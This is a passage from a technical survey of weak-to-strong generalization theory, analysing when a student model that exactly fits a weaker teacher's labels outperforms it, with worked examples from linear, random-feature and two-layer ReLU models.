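The lower limit, however, looks too high because of one step in the proof. The proof takes the correlation between the weak labels and the true feature to be that feature's share of the teacher's weights, which is about n^(−0.35) in the example. But the teacher's prediction multiplies each weight by the value of its feature, and the true feature's values are larger than an ordinary feature's by a factor of n^0.15. The correlation should therefore be about n^(−0.2), which is also the ratio that determines the teacher's accuracy. With this value, the student's ratio S/C is about n^(u/2 −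 0.45) instead of the proof's n^(u/2 − 0.6). This ratio grows with n whenever m is above n^0.9, so a student with between n and n^1.2 weak labels should also succeed, contrary to the theorem.

The problem is easier to see with an almost perfect teacher. Nearly all of its labels are correct, so the student should need about as many of them as it would need true labels. But the theorem's lower limit is n^(q_T + r_T − 1) times the one for true labels, however accurate the teacher is. The half of the theorem that the case for interpolation relies on is unaffected, since a stronger signal in the weak labels can only help the student.

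Wu and Sahai also extend the result to tasks where each input has several yes-or-no labels, with the same limits on m. In a task with many classes, an ordinary label names only the correct class, so each class has few positive examples. Surprisingly, in some cases a student would fail with m true labels of that kind but should succeed with m weak labels that give a separate yes or no for every class.

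### Simulations with 50 true labels

To test the theory, Wu and Sahai simulated the model with n = 50 and between 50 and about 160 weak labels. They trained eight teachers in each setting and 16 students per teacher. All the teachers had 239 features of nearly equal strength and performed close to random guessing.

Where the theory predicts success, the student had 2,500 features, ten of them favored, with an eigenvalue of about 24. Where it predicts failure, the student had 353 features, 22 of them favored, with an eigenvalue of only about 1.5. The paper reports that the theory correctly predicted which students would generalize, but accuracy rose gradually with m instead of jumping from chance to near perfection. In every setting, a student trained on m true labels outperformed both the teacher and the student trained on weak labels.

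These simulations can't show whether the theorem's lower limit is too high. For a teacher with equally strong features, the correlation with the truth is the same whether or not the calculation accounts for the feature values, so both calculations give the same limit.

In a second set of simulations, the student averaged the inputs that the teacher had labeled positive, without fitting the labels. This approximates the first few steps of gradient descent. The averaging student was significantly more accurate than the interpolating one, which Wu and Sahai take as support for the common view that early stopping helps.

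The ridge formula suggests why. With 160 weak labels and 2,500 features, the penalty d/m is about 16, which is less than the favored eigenvalue of 24. The interpolator therefore doesn't learn the favored features in proportion to their strength, and gives them about 2.5 times less weight, relative to the ordinary ones, than averaging does. Interpolation and averaging become equivalent only when the penalty is much larger than the favored eigenvalues, as it is in the theorem's limit. In a small problem, an exact fit can beat a weak teacher by a wide margin and still do worse than early stopping.

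### What the result depends on

Wu and Sahai assume Gaussian features, though they think the proof would also work for other distributions without heavy tails. Two of their other assumptions matter more.

The label must depend on a single strong direction. Wu and Sahai argue that the student's accuracy can't tend to 100% without something close to this. They note that the true label rarely lines up with one eigendirection in practice, so they expect real students to move between intermediate levels of accuracy. For example, suppose the label is the sign of a sum, and ordinary features contribute a fifth of the sum's variance. The student learns almost nothing about that fifth, so S/C can't exceed 2, and the student's accuracy can't exceed 85% in the range of m that the theorem covers. Medvedev and colleagues need a similar assumption for early stopping.

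The teacher's mistakes must also lie in directions that are weak for the student. If they lie in a direction of intermediate strength, Wu and Sahai expect the student to start imitating its teacher even while it has more features than weak labels. In the example, if the teacher's mistakes all came from one feature with an eigenvalue of 100 in the student, the student's accuracy with 10,000 weak labels would fall from 83% to about 77%. With an eigenvalue of 1,000, the student would learn the mistakes as readily as the truth, and its accuracy would match the teacher's 56%.

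It is hard to know how well this model describes real networks. Wu and Sahai point out that if fine-tuning changes a network's weights only slightly, the network behaves like a linear model with one feature per weight. The example's 32 million features would then correspond to a network with 32 million weights, which is small by current standards. But a network's size does not show whether the truth lies in its strong directions and its teacher's mistakes in its weak ones.

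### Where the teacher's noise goes

*Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman, 2025) gives a simpler example, for regression, that takes a few lines to work out.

The correct answer y is a Gaussian variable with variance 1. The teacher has one useful feature, h = √η·y + √(1 − η)·ζ, where ζ is independent noise with variance 1 and η, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly h correlates with y. The student's useful feature is y itself. Each model also has very many weak features that are pure noise.

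With enough true labels, the teacher learns to multiply h by its correlation with y, which is √η. Its predictions, and so the weak labels, are

√η·h = η·y + √(η(1 − η))·ζ.

The teacher's error, the difference between its labels and y, has two parts. The coefficient of y is too small by 1 − η, which contributes (1 − η)², and the noise contributes η(1 − η). The sum is L_T = 1 − η.

The student now fits these weak labels exactly. Since ζ is unrelated to y, the best coefficient for y is η, and the student's predictions on new inputs are about η·y. Its error is therefore L_S = (1 − η)². With η = 0.6, the teacher's error is 0.16 + 0.24 = 0.40, and the student's is 0.16.

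The student's training error is almost zero, so the student must also fit the noise in the weak labels, which has a variance of 0.24. It does this using the weak features, as in ordinary benign overfitting of random label noise. If there are a million weak features with a total variance of 10, and the student has 1,000 weak labels, fitting the noise adds an error of only 0.24 × 1,000/1,000,000, or 0.00024, on new inputs.

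The weak features also act as a ridge penalty, as in Wu and Sahai's model. Here the penalty is 10/1,000, or 0.01, which lowers the student's coefficient from 0.600 to 0.594 and raises its error from 0.160 to 0.165. This increase is negligible because the example requires the total variance of the weak features to be small compared with the number of weak labels.

The student's error is the square of the teacher's, as it was with early stopping and with Moniri and Hassani's weighted ridge penalty, but this example needs no early stopping or penalty.

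But the example is easier than Wu and Sahai's in one important way. The student's features contain no information about ζ, so to the student the teacher's mistakes are indistinguishable from random label noise. Even with unlimited weak labels, it could not learn to reproduce those mistakes on new inputs. A strong model trained on text similar to its teacher's will often be able to recognize whatever misled the teacher, and then this argument alone doesn't show that an exact fit is harmless.

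Xue and colleagues therefore also prove a general condition. They split each model's features into a principal part, which the available data determines well, and a remainder spread thinly over many directions. They show that only the part of the teacher's error that the student's principal features can express affects the student's predictions on new inputs. The student can fit the rest of the error perfectly on the training data without making those predictions worse.

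The theorem assumes that the student would be nearly perfect if trained on true labels, and that its remaining features are rich enough to fit any labels. If the part of the teacher's error that carries over to the student is smaller than the teacher's total error by a fixed amount Δ, then the student's training error is close to zero and L_S is at most about L_T − Δ. In the example, 0.16 of the teacher's error carries over and Δ is 0.24. Wu and Sahai's student could represent all of its teacher's mistakes, but in directions so weak that they count among the remaining features.

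### Exact fitting in a network that learns its features

Both proofs concern linear models on fixed features. *From Linear to Nonlinear*, which also supports early stopping when weak labels are abundant, finds benign overfitting when they are scarce. Its inputs resemble images made of patches. Some patches carry an easy signal, some a hard signal, and one contains only noise. In recognizing dogs, for example, the easy signal might be a face and the hard signal a tail.

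The teacher is a linear network that can learn only the easy signal. On inputs that contain only the hard signal, it does no better than chance and is wrong half the time. The student is a two-layer ReLU network that can use both signals without error.

Many inputs contain both signals. The teacher labels these correctly because of the easy signal, and the student can learn the hard signal from them. The student still has to fit the wrong labels on inputs that contain only the hard signal, which it can do by memorizing their noise patches. Because the noise is different in every input, memorizing it does little harm to accuracy on new ones. With enough weak labels the student comes close to the best possible accuracy, but with too few it overfits harmfully.

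The proof requires the noise to have many more dimensions than there are weak labels. *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* (2026) notes that almost all results on benign overfitting in neural networks similarly need data with far more dimensions than examples, and argues that a fixed dimension is often more realistic.

### Is this really fitting without regularization?

All these proofs use a minimum-norm interpolator, which is already regularized, so they don't show that an exact fit alone is harmless. In Wu and Sahai's model, if the teacher passes on its numerical scores, the teacher's own rule fits every weak label exactly, yet it is nearly useless. The student learns a different rule only because training selects a solution with smaller weights.

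The objection is correct, and the calculations above show how much regularization there is. In the example with 10,000 weak labels, the exact fit behaves on new inputs like ridge regression with a penalty of about 3,200, more than three times the largest eigenvalue. Xue and colleagues treat the penalty that the weak features supply as interchangeable with an explicit one. Their formulas contain only the sum of the two, which they call the effective regularization.

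Defenders of interpolation can reply that nobody has to add or tune this penalty, because gradient descent from zero on the squared error produces it automatically. Choosing a good stopping time or ridge penalty usually takes true labels. When nobody knows the right setting, a method with no settings to choose has an advantage over one that works better with the right setting.

The drawback is that nobody controls the strength of the penalty, which equals the total variance of the weak features divided by the number of weak labels. It may be too weak, as it was in the simulations with 50 true labels, where averaging did better. It also shrinks as weak labels are added, so a student that safely fits 10,000 of them may not safely fit 10 billion.

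## The case that limited data or limited width regularizes the student

When a student fits every weak label exactly, the number of labels determines how strongly the fit implicitly regularizes the student. Limiting the number of labels might therefore have an effect similar to early stopping. Zeinalpour and Najafi isolate this effect by giving teacher and student the same features and training rule. The student is not a stronger model than the teacher, and both train to convergence without an explicit penalty, but the student can still end up more accurate.

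### What a limited sample keeps

The teacher is the minimum-norm interpolator of n noisy true labels, with more features than labels (p > n). As before, the student's weights are the projection of the teacher's weights onto the span of the student's m inputs, so the student can outperform the teacher only if m < p.

This projection favours the strong directions. With two features of variance 1 and 0.01 and a single weak label, it keeps 91% of the first direction and 9% of the second, averaged over the random input. If the variances were equal, it would keep half of each. Zeinalpour and Najafi prove more generally, for Gaussian inputs, that the shares kept add up to m, that a direction with a larger eigenvalue never has a smaller share, and that every share is strictly between 0 and 1. So there is no sharp cutoff, and the student loses some of even the strongest direction.

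The projection also moves error from one feature to another. In the two-feature example, the teacher's weight on the weak feature affects the label, and a student with only one label attributes most of that effect to the strong feature. The student improves on the teacher if the teacher errors it drops outweigh the signal it loses and the errors it moves between features.

### When all directions are equally strong

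The simplest case to work out is the one in which every feature has variance 1. Let β be the true weights, e the error in the teacher's weights and P the projection. The student's weights are P(β + e), so they differ from the truth by Pe − (β − Pβ). The first term lies in the span of the student's inputs and the second is perpendicular to it, so their squared lengths add. Since no direction is special, P keeps on average a share r = m/p of the squared length of any fixed vector. On the scale where always predicting zero has an error of 1, this gives

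L_S = r·L_T + (1 − r)·1,

and the gain is L_T − L_S = (1 − r)(L_T − 1).

So the student beats its teacher only if the teacher is worse than predicting zero, as in Moniri and Hassani's setting without a penalty.

Zeinalpour and Najafi remark that in this case no gain is possible without a ridge penalty, because the projection shrinks signal and error by the same factor. This holds if the teacher does better than predicting zero, but a gain is possible if it does worse. If s is the noise variance divided by the signal variance, the teacher's error is about 1 − n/p + s·n/(p − n). *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* points out that a minimum-norm interpolator of this kind is always worse than predicting zero when the noise is at least as strong as the signal. With weaker noise, it is worse when n/p is above 1 − s. When all the eigenvalues are equal, Zeinalpour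 and Najafi's general formula for the gain is positive under the same condition.

Suppose p is 400, n is 200 and the noise is as strong as the signal. The teacher's error is 1.5, and a student with 100 weak labels has an error of 1.125. The student beats its teacher, but a student with no labels would predict zero and have an error of 1, and each added label increases its error on average. The ridge penalties that Moniri and Hassani studied can produce gains from much better teachers than this one.

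### When the eigenvalues fall with rank

A useful gain requires directions of unequal strength. Zeinalpour and Najafi set the i-th eigenvalue to 1/i^α, with α above 1, so the eigenvalues fall faster when α is larger. They draw the true weights at random with the same variance in every direction. As the number of features p grows, n stays a fixed fraction of p.

The result is easiest to see when m is large but still a tiny fraction of p. Let V be the part of the teacher's error that comes from label noise. The teacher spreads V almost evenly over about as many directions as it had true labels. A student with far fewer labels can resolve only about the first m directions, so nearly all of V lies in directions too weak for it to resolve. This part of the weak labels therefore acts like random label noise with variance V when the student is trained.

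The student still has to fit it. For eigenvalues of this form, a minimum-norm interpolator that fits noise of variance V adds (α − 1)V to its test error. The student's error from the teacher's noise is therefore (α − 1)V, where the teacher's was V. The signal that the student misses shrinks toward zero as m grows, so the gain tends to

V − (α − 1)V = (2 − α)V,

which is the limit that Zeinalpour and Najafi derive. At α = 1.2 the student removes 80% of the teacher's noise error, at 1.8 it removes 20%, and above 2 it makes the error worse. As α approaches 1, fitting the noise costs almost nothing, in line with the narrow range of eigenvalues for which Bartlett and colleagues found overfitting to be benign.

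The full theorem also covers students with larger and smaller samples.

| Exponent α | m is a fixed fraction of p | m stays fixed as p grows, low noise |
|---|---|---|
| Between 1 and 2 | Gain at every fraction below 1 | Loss at m = 1, gain above a threshold |
| Exactly 2 | Gain at every fraction below 1 | Not covered |
| Between 2 and about 2.41 | Gain only above a critical fraction | No gain at any m |

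For α between 2 and 1 + √2 (about 2.41), a fixed number of weak labels never helps at low noise, however large that number is, but a number that grows in proportion to p does. For larger α, Zeinalpour and Najafi prove a loss when the number of weak labels is a small fraction of p. The result at larger fractions depends on the teacher's ratio of features to true labels, and part of that case is open.

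When α is below 2, the threshold in the last column is the number of labels m at which the lost signal equals the noise removed. The lost signal is about c/m^(α − 1), where c = [(π/α)/sin(π/α)]^α, so the threshold is m = [c/((2 − α)V)]^(1/(α − 1)). A less noisy teacher has a smaller V, so its student needs more labels before it gains anything.

The proofs replace the random matrices with a deterministic formula. This is justified when m, n and p all grow in proportion, but Zeinalpour and Najafi assume that the formula still holds for much smaller m. They conjecture but do not prove that other gradually falling eigenvalues behave the same way.

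Wu and colleagues proved that a student with a tuned ridge penalty can improve at a faster rate than its teacher as true labels are added, but they note that the same does not hold for ridgeless linear regression. This is compatible with Zeinalpour and Najafi's result, in which the student removes a fraction of the teacher's error. When m and n are fixed fractions of p, the error of both models levels off at a constant instead of shrinking.

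### The simulations, and how good the students are

Zeinalpour and Najafi checked the formula with 400 features and 200 true labels, averaging over 1,000 trials for each of four combinations of α and noise. The table adds the teacher's error, calculated from their formula.

| α | Noise variance | L_T | m with a gain, simulated | m with a gain, predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 0.5 | 0.48 | Above 17 | Above 15 |
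| 1.8 | 2 | 1.9 | All | All |
| 2.2 | 0.5 | 0.68 | Above 38 | Above 34 |
| 2.2 | 2 | 2.7 | Below 3 and above 29 | Below 4 and above 28 |

All of these ranges end at m = 400, where the student becomes a copy of the teacher. The formula does well, considering that the theory describes the limit of large p and there are only 400 features here. The simpler threshold formula above is only a rough guide at this level of noise, since it gives about 31 for the first row.

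In the last row, the student gains with one or two labels, loses with 3 to 29, and gains again with more. Zeinalpour and Najafi explain the first range by noise concentrated near strong directions. A simpler explanation may be that the teacher's error, 2.7, is far worse than that of always predicting zero, so a student that learns very little from this teacher does better than one that learns more. The second row has the same problem. Its student gains at every m, but for most of the range its error is around 1.5, which is also worse than always predicting zero.

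The first row is more interesting because its teacher has learned something. With 100 weak labels, the formula gives the student an error of about 0.38, compared with the teacher's 0.48, without early stopping, a penalty or a better model. But with the best ridge penalty, the teacher would have reached about 0.07 from the same 200 true labels. The student therefore recovers only a small part of the accuracy that the teacher lost by fitting its noisy labels exactly.

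The gain falls toward zero again as m approaches 400, the top of the range. Zeinalpour and Najafi point to a similar decline in a large study of distillation between language models.

### When the student's width is limited too

Their second setting is the linear random-feature network that Medvedev and colleagues used to argue for early stopping. As before, the teacher errs only because it is narrow, and the target depends only on the k of p coordinates that have high variance. The student has N_S random units and trains to convergence on m weak labels without a regularization penalty.

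If m and N_S are both above p, the student copies the teacher. If either is below k, the student can't recover the signal and does worse than the teacher. Between these extremes, the student can beat the teacher, but only if the smaller of the two is within a certain range and the other is large enough.

In one of their simulations, p is 400, k is 20 and the teacher has 16 units. For a student with 320 units, the theorem gives three ranges:

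- **From about 45 to 143 weak labels, the student gains.** Labels are the scarce resource here, and beyond 143 they let through too much of the teacher's error.
- **From about 143 to 649, it loses.** This range surrounds m = 320, where the student has just enough units to fit every label, and its weights become very large.
- **Above about 649, it gains, however many labels there are.** Width is now the scarce resource. A student with 320 units can't reproduce every function of 400 coordinates, so extra labels only make its fit less random.

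The same pattern appears when the width varies. With 200 weak labels, the student gains if it has between about 25 and 95 units, or more than 430. The simulated gains followed the predicted curves closely, except near m = N_S, where the student's error is very unstable.

This window does not always exist. When k was 80 and the teacher had 64 units, the theorem predicted that a student with 320 units would gain only with more than about 686 labels, and in the simulation the gain began at about 761. The theorem also implies that a student of practically unlimited width gains whenever m is between 2k and p. Medvedev and colleagues had to stop such a student early because its weak labels were unlimited, but with a limited number of labels it can train to convergence and still beat its teacher.

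In this setting, the student can outperform the teacher only if it has more units, because the teacher is already the best model of its width. In the regression case, the student could improve on an identical teacher because the teacher had overfitted noisy labels.

The theorem determines only whether the gain is positive, and the gain becomes very small for large p. The number of strong coordinates grows with p while the total variance of the weak ones stays fixed, so the weak coordinates contribute a shrinking share of the teacher's predictions. That contribution is the only part of the teacher's error that the student can filter out. Medvedev and colleagues study a different limit, in which the number of strong coordinates can stay fixed and the student's error can shrink to roughly the square of the teacher's.

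### Errors the student cannot express

A student with limited features has an advantage that doesn't depend on a shortage of labels. Given unlimited weak labels, it learns the projection of the teacher's function onto the functions that its own features can express. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, work out exactly what this does to the error. The student keeps the part of the teacher's error that its features can express, and it adds the part of the truth that they can't. So

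gain = (teacher's error outside the student's features) − (truth outside the student's features).

If the student's features can express the true function, the second term is zero. Training to convergence then never makes the student worse than its teacher, and the gain is the part of the teacher's error that the student can't express. If the features can't express the true function, whether the student does better than its teacher depends on which of the two terms is larger.

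The weak labels alone aren't enough to tell which is larger. Li and Cai construct two cases with the same inputs, teacher and trained student, but different true answers. In one case the student's squared error is 3 lower than the teacher's, and in the other it is 1 higher. Checking whether an exact fit has helped therefore requires some true labels or an assumption about the truth.

Dong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Discrepancies are Virtue*, extend this kind of analysis to a teacher that learned from noisy labels and a student with a finite sample. They assume that both models can express the truth almost perfectly, so nearly all the error is variance caused by the noise. The teacher's features span d_T directions and the student's span d_S. The overlap q is the sum of the squared cosines of the angles between these two spaces. It is 0 if the spaces are perpendicular and d_T if the student's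 space contains the teacher's. Both models train without a penalty, with n above d_T + 1 and m above d_S.

For Gaussian features and noise of variance σ², the teacher's variance is

σ²·d_T/(n − d_T − 1),

and the student's is

σ²·[q + (d_S/m)(d_T − q)]/(n − d_T − 1).

The student inherits all of the teacher's noise along the q directions they share, and more weak labels don't reduce it. The rest of the teacher's noise is unrelated to the student's features, so it acts like random label noise and averages out as m grows. Dong and colleagues give the example of a teacher that recognizes a car's brand from its body design and a student that recognizes it from the logo. The teacher's mistakes about body design have no consistent relation to the logo, so the student doesn't learn them.

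Suppose d_T is 200, d_S is 100 and m is 1,000. If q is 10, the student's variance is (10 + 0.1 × 190)/200, or 14.5% of the teacher's. If q is 90, the student's variance is 50.5% of the teacher's. With unlimited weak labels, these percentages fall to 5% and 45%. If q equals d_T, the student has the same variance as the teacher.

This has the same cause as the regression example from Xue and colleagues, in which the student's features contained no information about the teacher's noise. But Dong and colleagues' student has more weak labels than feature directions, so it can't fit the labels exactly, even when trained to convergence, and doesn't have to memorize the noise.

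### What Dong and colleagues' experiments found

Simulations with these dimensions matched the formulas. With an overlap of 10 and noise of variance 0.01, the student beat its teacher, and for moderate n and large m it also beat the same student model trained directly on the n true labels. As n increased, direct training eventually did better. With an overlap of 90, the student beat the teacher but not direct training. When the noise was too low to dominate the error, the student sometimes did not beat even the teacher.

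Dong and colleagues then estimated people's ages from photographs of faces. The student was a version of CLIP, a model pretrained on images and text, and the teachers were five ResNets, an older family of image models. They trained only a final linear layer in each model, with a ridge penalty of one millionth. The performance gap recovered tended to be higher for teachers with a smaller relative overlap, q/d_T. The relative overlap was about 58% for the three larger ResNets and 87% for the two smaller ones.

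This comparison is weaker evidence than it appears. The models have different numbers of features, so Dong and colleagues matched them with a random rotation before measuring the overlap, which scrambles any real alignment between them. Two randomly oriented spaces of dimensions d_S and d_T inside a D-dimensional space have an average overlap of d_S·d_T/D. For all five teachers, the reported overlap is within 0.2% of this value, with D equal to the smaller model's feature count. The estimates therefore depend on these dimensions and don't measure whether the models share features. The student recovered more of the gap with some teachers than with others, but the experiment doesn't show that overlap was the reason.

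A second experiment tests the explanation more directly. When Dong and colleagues added random noise to the ages in the training data, the student recovered a larger share of the performance gap. The same happened when they flipped some labels in a digit-classification task with a different student. The formula predicts this if the student gains by averaging out the effects of label noise on its teacher.

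Dong and colleagues' student needs no penalty only because they assume its feature eigenvalues are zero beyond the first d_S directions. In real models the eigenvalues fall quickly but don't reach zero, so the student can fit the teacher's noise in the directions with small eigenvalues. For that case, they use ridge penalties for both models, and their bound on the student's error depends on choosing the two penalties carefully.

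## What decides whether memorizing weak labels helps or hurts

A student identical to its teacher has no gain. The disagreement is about when memorizing the teacher's labels on a sample makes the student copy the teacher on every input.

### Disagreement on new inputs

*Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur, 2024) proves that L_S ≤ L_T − misfit, where the misfit is the average squared difference between the student's and the teacher's predictions on new inputs. The gain is therefore at least as large as the misfit. The proof assumes that the student has unlimited weak labels, can express the truth, and can express any weighted average of two functions it can express, as linear models on fixed features can. Training then picks the expressible function closest to the teacher. In the triangle formed by the teacher, the student and the truth,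 the angle at the student is at least 90 degrees, so the inequality follows from Pythagoras's theorem. In experiments on synthetic data and on the physical properties of molecules, the gain almost exactly equaled the misfit. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (2025) extends the inequality to other loss functions, but notes that it doesn't guarantee a significant gain with every teacher.

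Disagreement doesn't always help. When Charikar and colleagues swapped the roles, so that the better model was the teacher, the student's error exceeded the teacher's by about the misfit. But a small misfit means a small gain, because √L_S is at least √L_T − √misfit for any student. If the teacher's error is 0.10 and the misfit is 0.001, the gain is at most 0.019.

Training loss is a poor guide to the misfit. In the regression example from Xue and colleagues, the student fits every weak label, yet it differs from its teacher by 0.24 on new inputs, and its gain is also 0.24. Charikar and colleagues also prove a finite-sample version of their inequality, but its error terms are small only when the student has far more weak labels than it could memorize. It therefore gives no guarantee for students that can memorize all their weak labels.

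### The same student with more labels

In the earlier example, where the student has 32 million features, Wu and Sahai's theorem applies only up to about 32,000 labels. Medvedev and colleagues assume unlimited labels. Extending the example's rough calculation beyond the theorem's range gives an estimate for the label counts in between.

The teacher's accuracy is 56% throughout, and the student always trains to convergence with no explicit penalty.

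| Weak labels | Implicit ridge penalty | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3,200 | 83% |
| 100,000 | 320 | 85% |
| 1 million | 31 | 73% |
| 10 million | 2 | 58% |
| 1 billion | 0 | 56% |

Extra labels help at first because the student is still learning the favored feature that carries the truth. By 100,000 labels, it has learned about three quarters of what the labels contain about that feature. After that, more labels mainly weaken the implicit penalty, and the labels the student memorizes through its ordinary features start to disturb its predictions on new inputs. Most of the gain is gone at 10 million labels, when the student still has three times as many features as labels.

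The extra labels still help if something replaces the lost penalty. With 10 million labels and an explicit ridge penalty of about 300, the same calculation gives a student accuracy of about 96%. So in this one model, an exact fit does no harm when labels are scarce, but with plentiful labels it is less accurate than a fit with a suitable penalty.

Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, prove how fast the misfit disappears in another setting, where the teacher is linear in d_T equally strong features and the student is an extremely wide random-feature model with a fixed ridge penalty. With m weak labels, the misfit tends to B(1 − m/d_T), where B is the variance of the random part of the teacher's weights. It falls linearly as labels are added and reaches zero when m = d_T.

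Xu and colleagues prove that the gain in this example equals the misfit, which is positive for any m below d_T. However, they assume that the non-random part of the teacher's weights has bounded length while the random part grows with d_T. The teacher's predictions are then almost entirely noise, and the teacher's error is 1 + B on the usual scale, which is worse than always predicting zero. The earlier formula for equally strong features, (1 − m/p)(L_T − 1), gives the same gain.

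*Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025), the language-model study that Zeinalpour and Najafi compare with their own results, fits this pattern. They report that the gain in that study fell toward zero even when the student was much larger than the teacher.

### One model with both outcomes

Oh, Song and Yun, in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, found harmless memorization, harmful memorization and a need for early stopping in a single model.

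Each input has two signal patches and one patch of random noise in d dimensions. The signals can be both easy, both hard, or one of each. For a given label, the easy signal is always the same vector, while the hard signal is a vector whose sign is positive half the time and negative the other half.

The linear teacher can't use the hard signal because it applies one filter to every patch and adds the results, so its responses to the signal's two versions cancel. It guesses on inputs that contain only the hard signal. If these make up 30% of inputs, about 15% of the weak labels are wrong.

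The ReLU student can use separate filters for the two versions. It can lower its training loss either by learning signals, including the hard signal in mixed inputs, or by memorizing noise patches. The number of weak labels determines which dominates.

### The threshold when labels are scarce

When there are few labels compared with the dimension of the noise, the student fits them mostly by memorizing noise. Oh and colleagues prove that it reaches a training loss near zero and that the result then depends on

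Q = m·b²·h⁴/(σ⁴·d).

Here b is the share of mixed inputs, h is the length of the hard signal, and the noise has d coordinates, each with standard deviation σ. If Q is above a constant, overfitting is benign and the student's error rate shrinks exponentially as Q grows. The error rate also has a similar term for the easy signals, which is usually smaller. If Q is below another constant, overfitting is harmful. The theorem doesn't give values for the constants.

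Q is the square of the ratio between the trained student's responses to the hard signal and to the noise in a new input. The response to the hard signal is proportional to m·b·h², because the mixed inputs all push the same filters in the same directions. The student also responds to a new noise patch through chance overlap with the noise patches it memorized, but these responses partly cancel, leaving a total of about √m·σ²·√d. Doubling the number of labels doubles Q, and so does making the hard signal 19% longer.

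In this theorem, "harmful" means only that the student's error rate is at least 0.12 times the share of hard-only inputs, while the teacher's is about 0.5 times that share. A student below the threshold could therefore still be much better than its teacher without contradicting the theorem. The theorem also requires mixed inputs to be far more common than hard-only ones, so that correct labels outnumber wrong ones among inputs that contain the hard signal.

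### What happens when labels are plentiful

In one training step, the shared hard signal changes the student's output on a training input in proportion to b·h², and the input's own noise patch changes it in proportion to σ²d/m. When m is well above σ²d/(b·h²), the student therefore learns the signals before it memorizes much noise.

Oh and colleagues' early-stopping theorem covers this case. At the stopping time, the student's error on new inputs has the same kind of small bound as in the benign case. Its training accuracy against the weak labels, however, only equals the teacher's accuracy, because the student disagrees with every wrong label.

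The theorem covers only that stopping time, and Oh and colleagues leave open what happens if training continues. In their experiments, the student's accuracy on new inputs often fell after the early phase, then leveled off close to or below the teacher's.

Their explanation is that the student forgets the hard signal. The worse the student fits an example, the more that example influences the weights. Suppose the student gives odds of 20 to 1 in favor of the true label on every training input. A correctly labeled input then pushes on the weights with a strength of about 0.05, and a mislabeled one with a strength of about 0.95. The mixed inputs that taught the student the hard signal now have almost no influence. Half of the hard-only inputs are mislabeled, and these push about 20 times as hard as the correctly labeled ones, so they gradually undo what the student has learned.

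When labels are scarce, this imbalance doesn't develop. The student fits correctly and incorrectly labeled examples alike through their noise patches, so all examples keep roughly equal influence, and the correctly labeled majority determines what the student learns about the hard signal.

### The experiments

Oh and colleagues simulated this model with 2,000 noise dimensions and a noise level σ of 0.1. The easy and hard signals had lengths 0.4 and 0.35, and 40% of inputs were easy-only, 30% hard-only and 30% mixed. The teacher trained on 5,000 true labels and reached 85.1% accuracy, about the best possible for a linear network here.

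| Weak labels | Q | Result of training |
|---|---|---|
| 75 | 0.5 | Fits all labels, accuracy on new inputs stays close to the teacher's |
| 2,000 | 13.5 | Accuracy on new inputs ends above the teacher's |
| 20,000 | 135 | Near-perfect accuracy early on, then a decline as the student fits the wrong labels |

The values of Q agree with the theorem, but the run with 2,000 labels doesn't meet its conditions. With these settings, the proof for scarce labels needs m to be well below about 114, and the plentiful case starts at about 544, before an unspecified constant. So training to convergence on 2,000 labels still helped well outside the range where Oh and colleagues proved it would. The simulations show that the outcome changes somewhere between 2,000 and 20,000 labels, but they don't narrow it down further.

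Another experiment used a modified version of MNIST. Each input joined two images of the same parity side by side, with noise in place of each image's border. Digits 4 to 9 were dimmed to 2% of their brightness to serve as hard signals. The task was to classify the digits as even or odd. The teacher was a small network with one hidden layer, trained on 500 true labels, and the student was a larger convolutional network trained for 300 passes over its weak labels. The table shows averages over five runs.

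| Weak labels | Teacher's accuracy | Student's accuracy | Difference in points | Standard deviation of student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 86.1% | 84.6% | −1.4 | 4.0 |
| 1,000 | 85.9% | 88.3% | +2.4 | 1.3 |
| 1,500 | 86.4% | 88.5% | +2.0 | 2.9 |
| 2,000 | 86.7% | 87.4% | +0.8 | 2.7 |
| 2,500 | 85.9% | 86.6% | +0.7 | 1.2 |

The gain rises and then falls, as the theory predicts. But with five runs and standard deviations this large, the fall could easily be chance. The experiment also used data designed to fit the theory, so it is weak evidence of how often real tasks behave this way.

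### Mistakes that look random to the student

The amount of data isn't the only thing that matters, because some mistakes are much easier to learn than others.

Suppose first that the teacher's mistakes are random, so that each weak label has a 10% chance of being wrong, whatever the input. This is the usual setting for benign overfitting. With unlimited labels the student needs no regularization, because the true label is still the most accurate prediction of a randomly corrupted one.

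At the other extreme, the teacher's mistakes follow a simple rule. For example, it might mark long answers as correct too often. A student that already has a strong feature for length can learn this from a modest number of labels and will then make the same mistake on new answers.

The size of the teacher's error doesn't determine whether the student does better or worse than the teacher. Li and Cai construct two situations in which the teachers have the same average squared error, 5, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. The only difference is whether the largest part of the teachers' error lies inside or outside what the student's features can express.

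Most real mistakes probably fall between the two extremes, following a rule that the student needs a lot of data to learn. Wu and Sahai's teacher is an example, because its rule is spread over a million weak features. Similarly, in Oh and colleagues' model, the teacher's prediction on many hard-only inputs is the sign of a linear function of the noise patch. With 2,000 noise dimensions, a student can't learn this function from 75 labels, but it might from 20,000. This could be a second reason, besides forgetting, for the late decline in accuracy.

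Wu and Sahai conjecture that imitation starts early when the mistakes lie in a direction of intermediate strength for the student. Even then, they expect a gain to be possible for some numbers of labels, with a wider range when that direction is weaker.

The running example supports the conjecture. If all the teacher's mistakes come from one feature with an eigenvalue of 100, the student's accuracy falls from 77% with 10,000 labels to about 67% with 100,000 and 58% with a million. When the mistakes are spread over ordinary features, accuracy is 85% with 100,000 labels and 73% with a million. So a single moderately strong feature is enough to remove nearly all of the gain when the student has only one label for every 32 features.

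### Must enough data teach the student the teacher's mistakes?

The 2025 GreaterWrong post *Weak-To-Strong Generalization* raises this worry in Bayesian terms. A Bayesian learner shifts its belief toward whichever hypothesis predicts the data best. If the strong model can represent everything the weak model can, one of its hypotheses is that the labels follow the teacher's rule exactly. With enough labels, the learner should come to favor that hypothesis.

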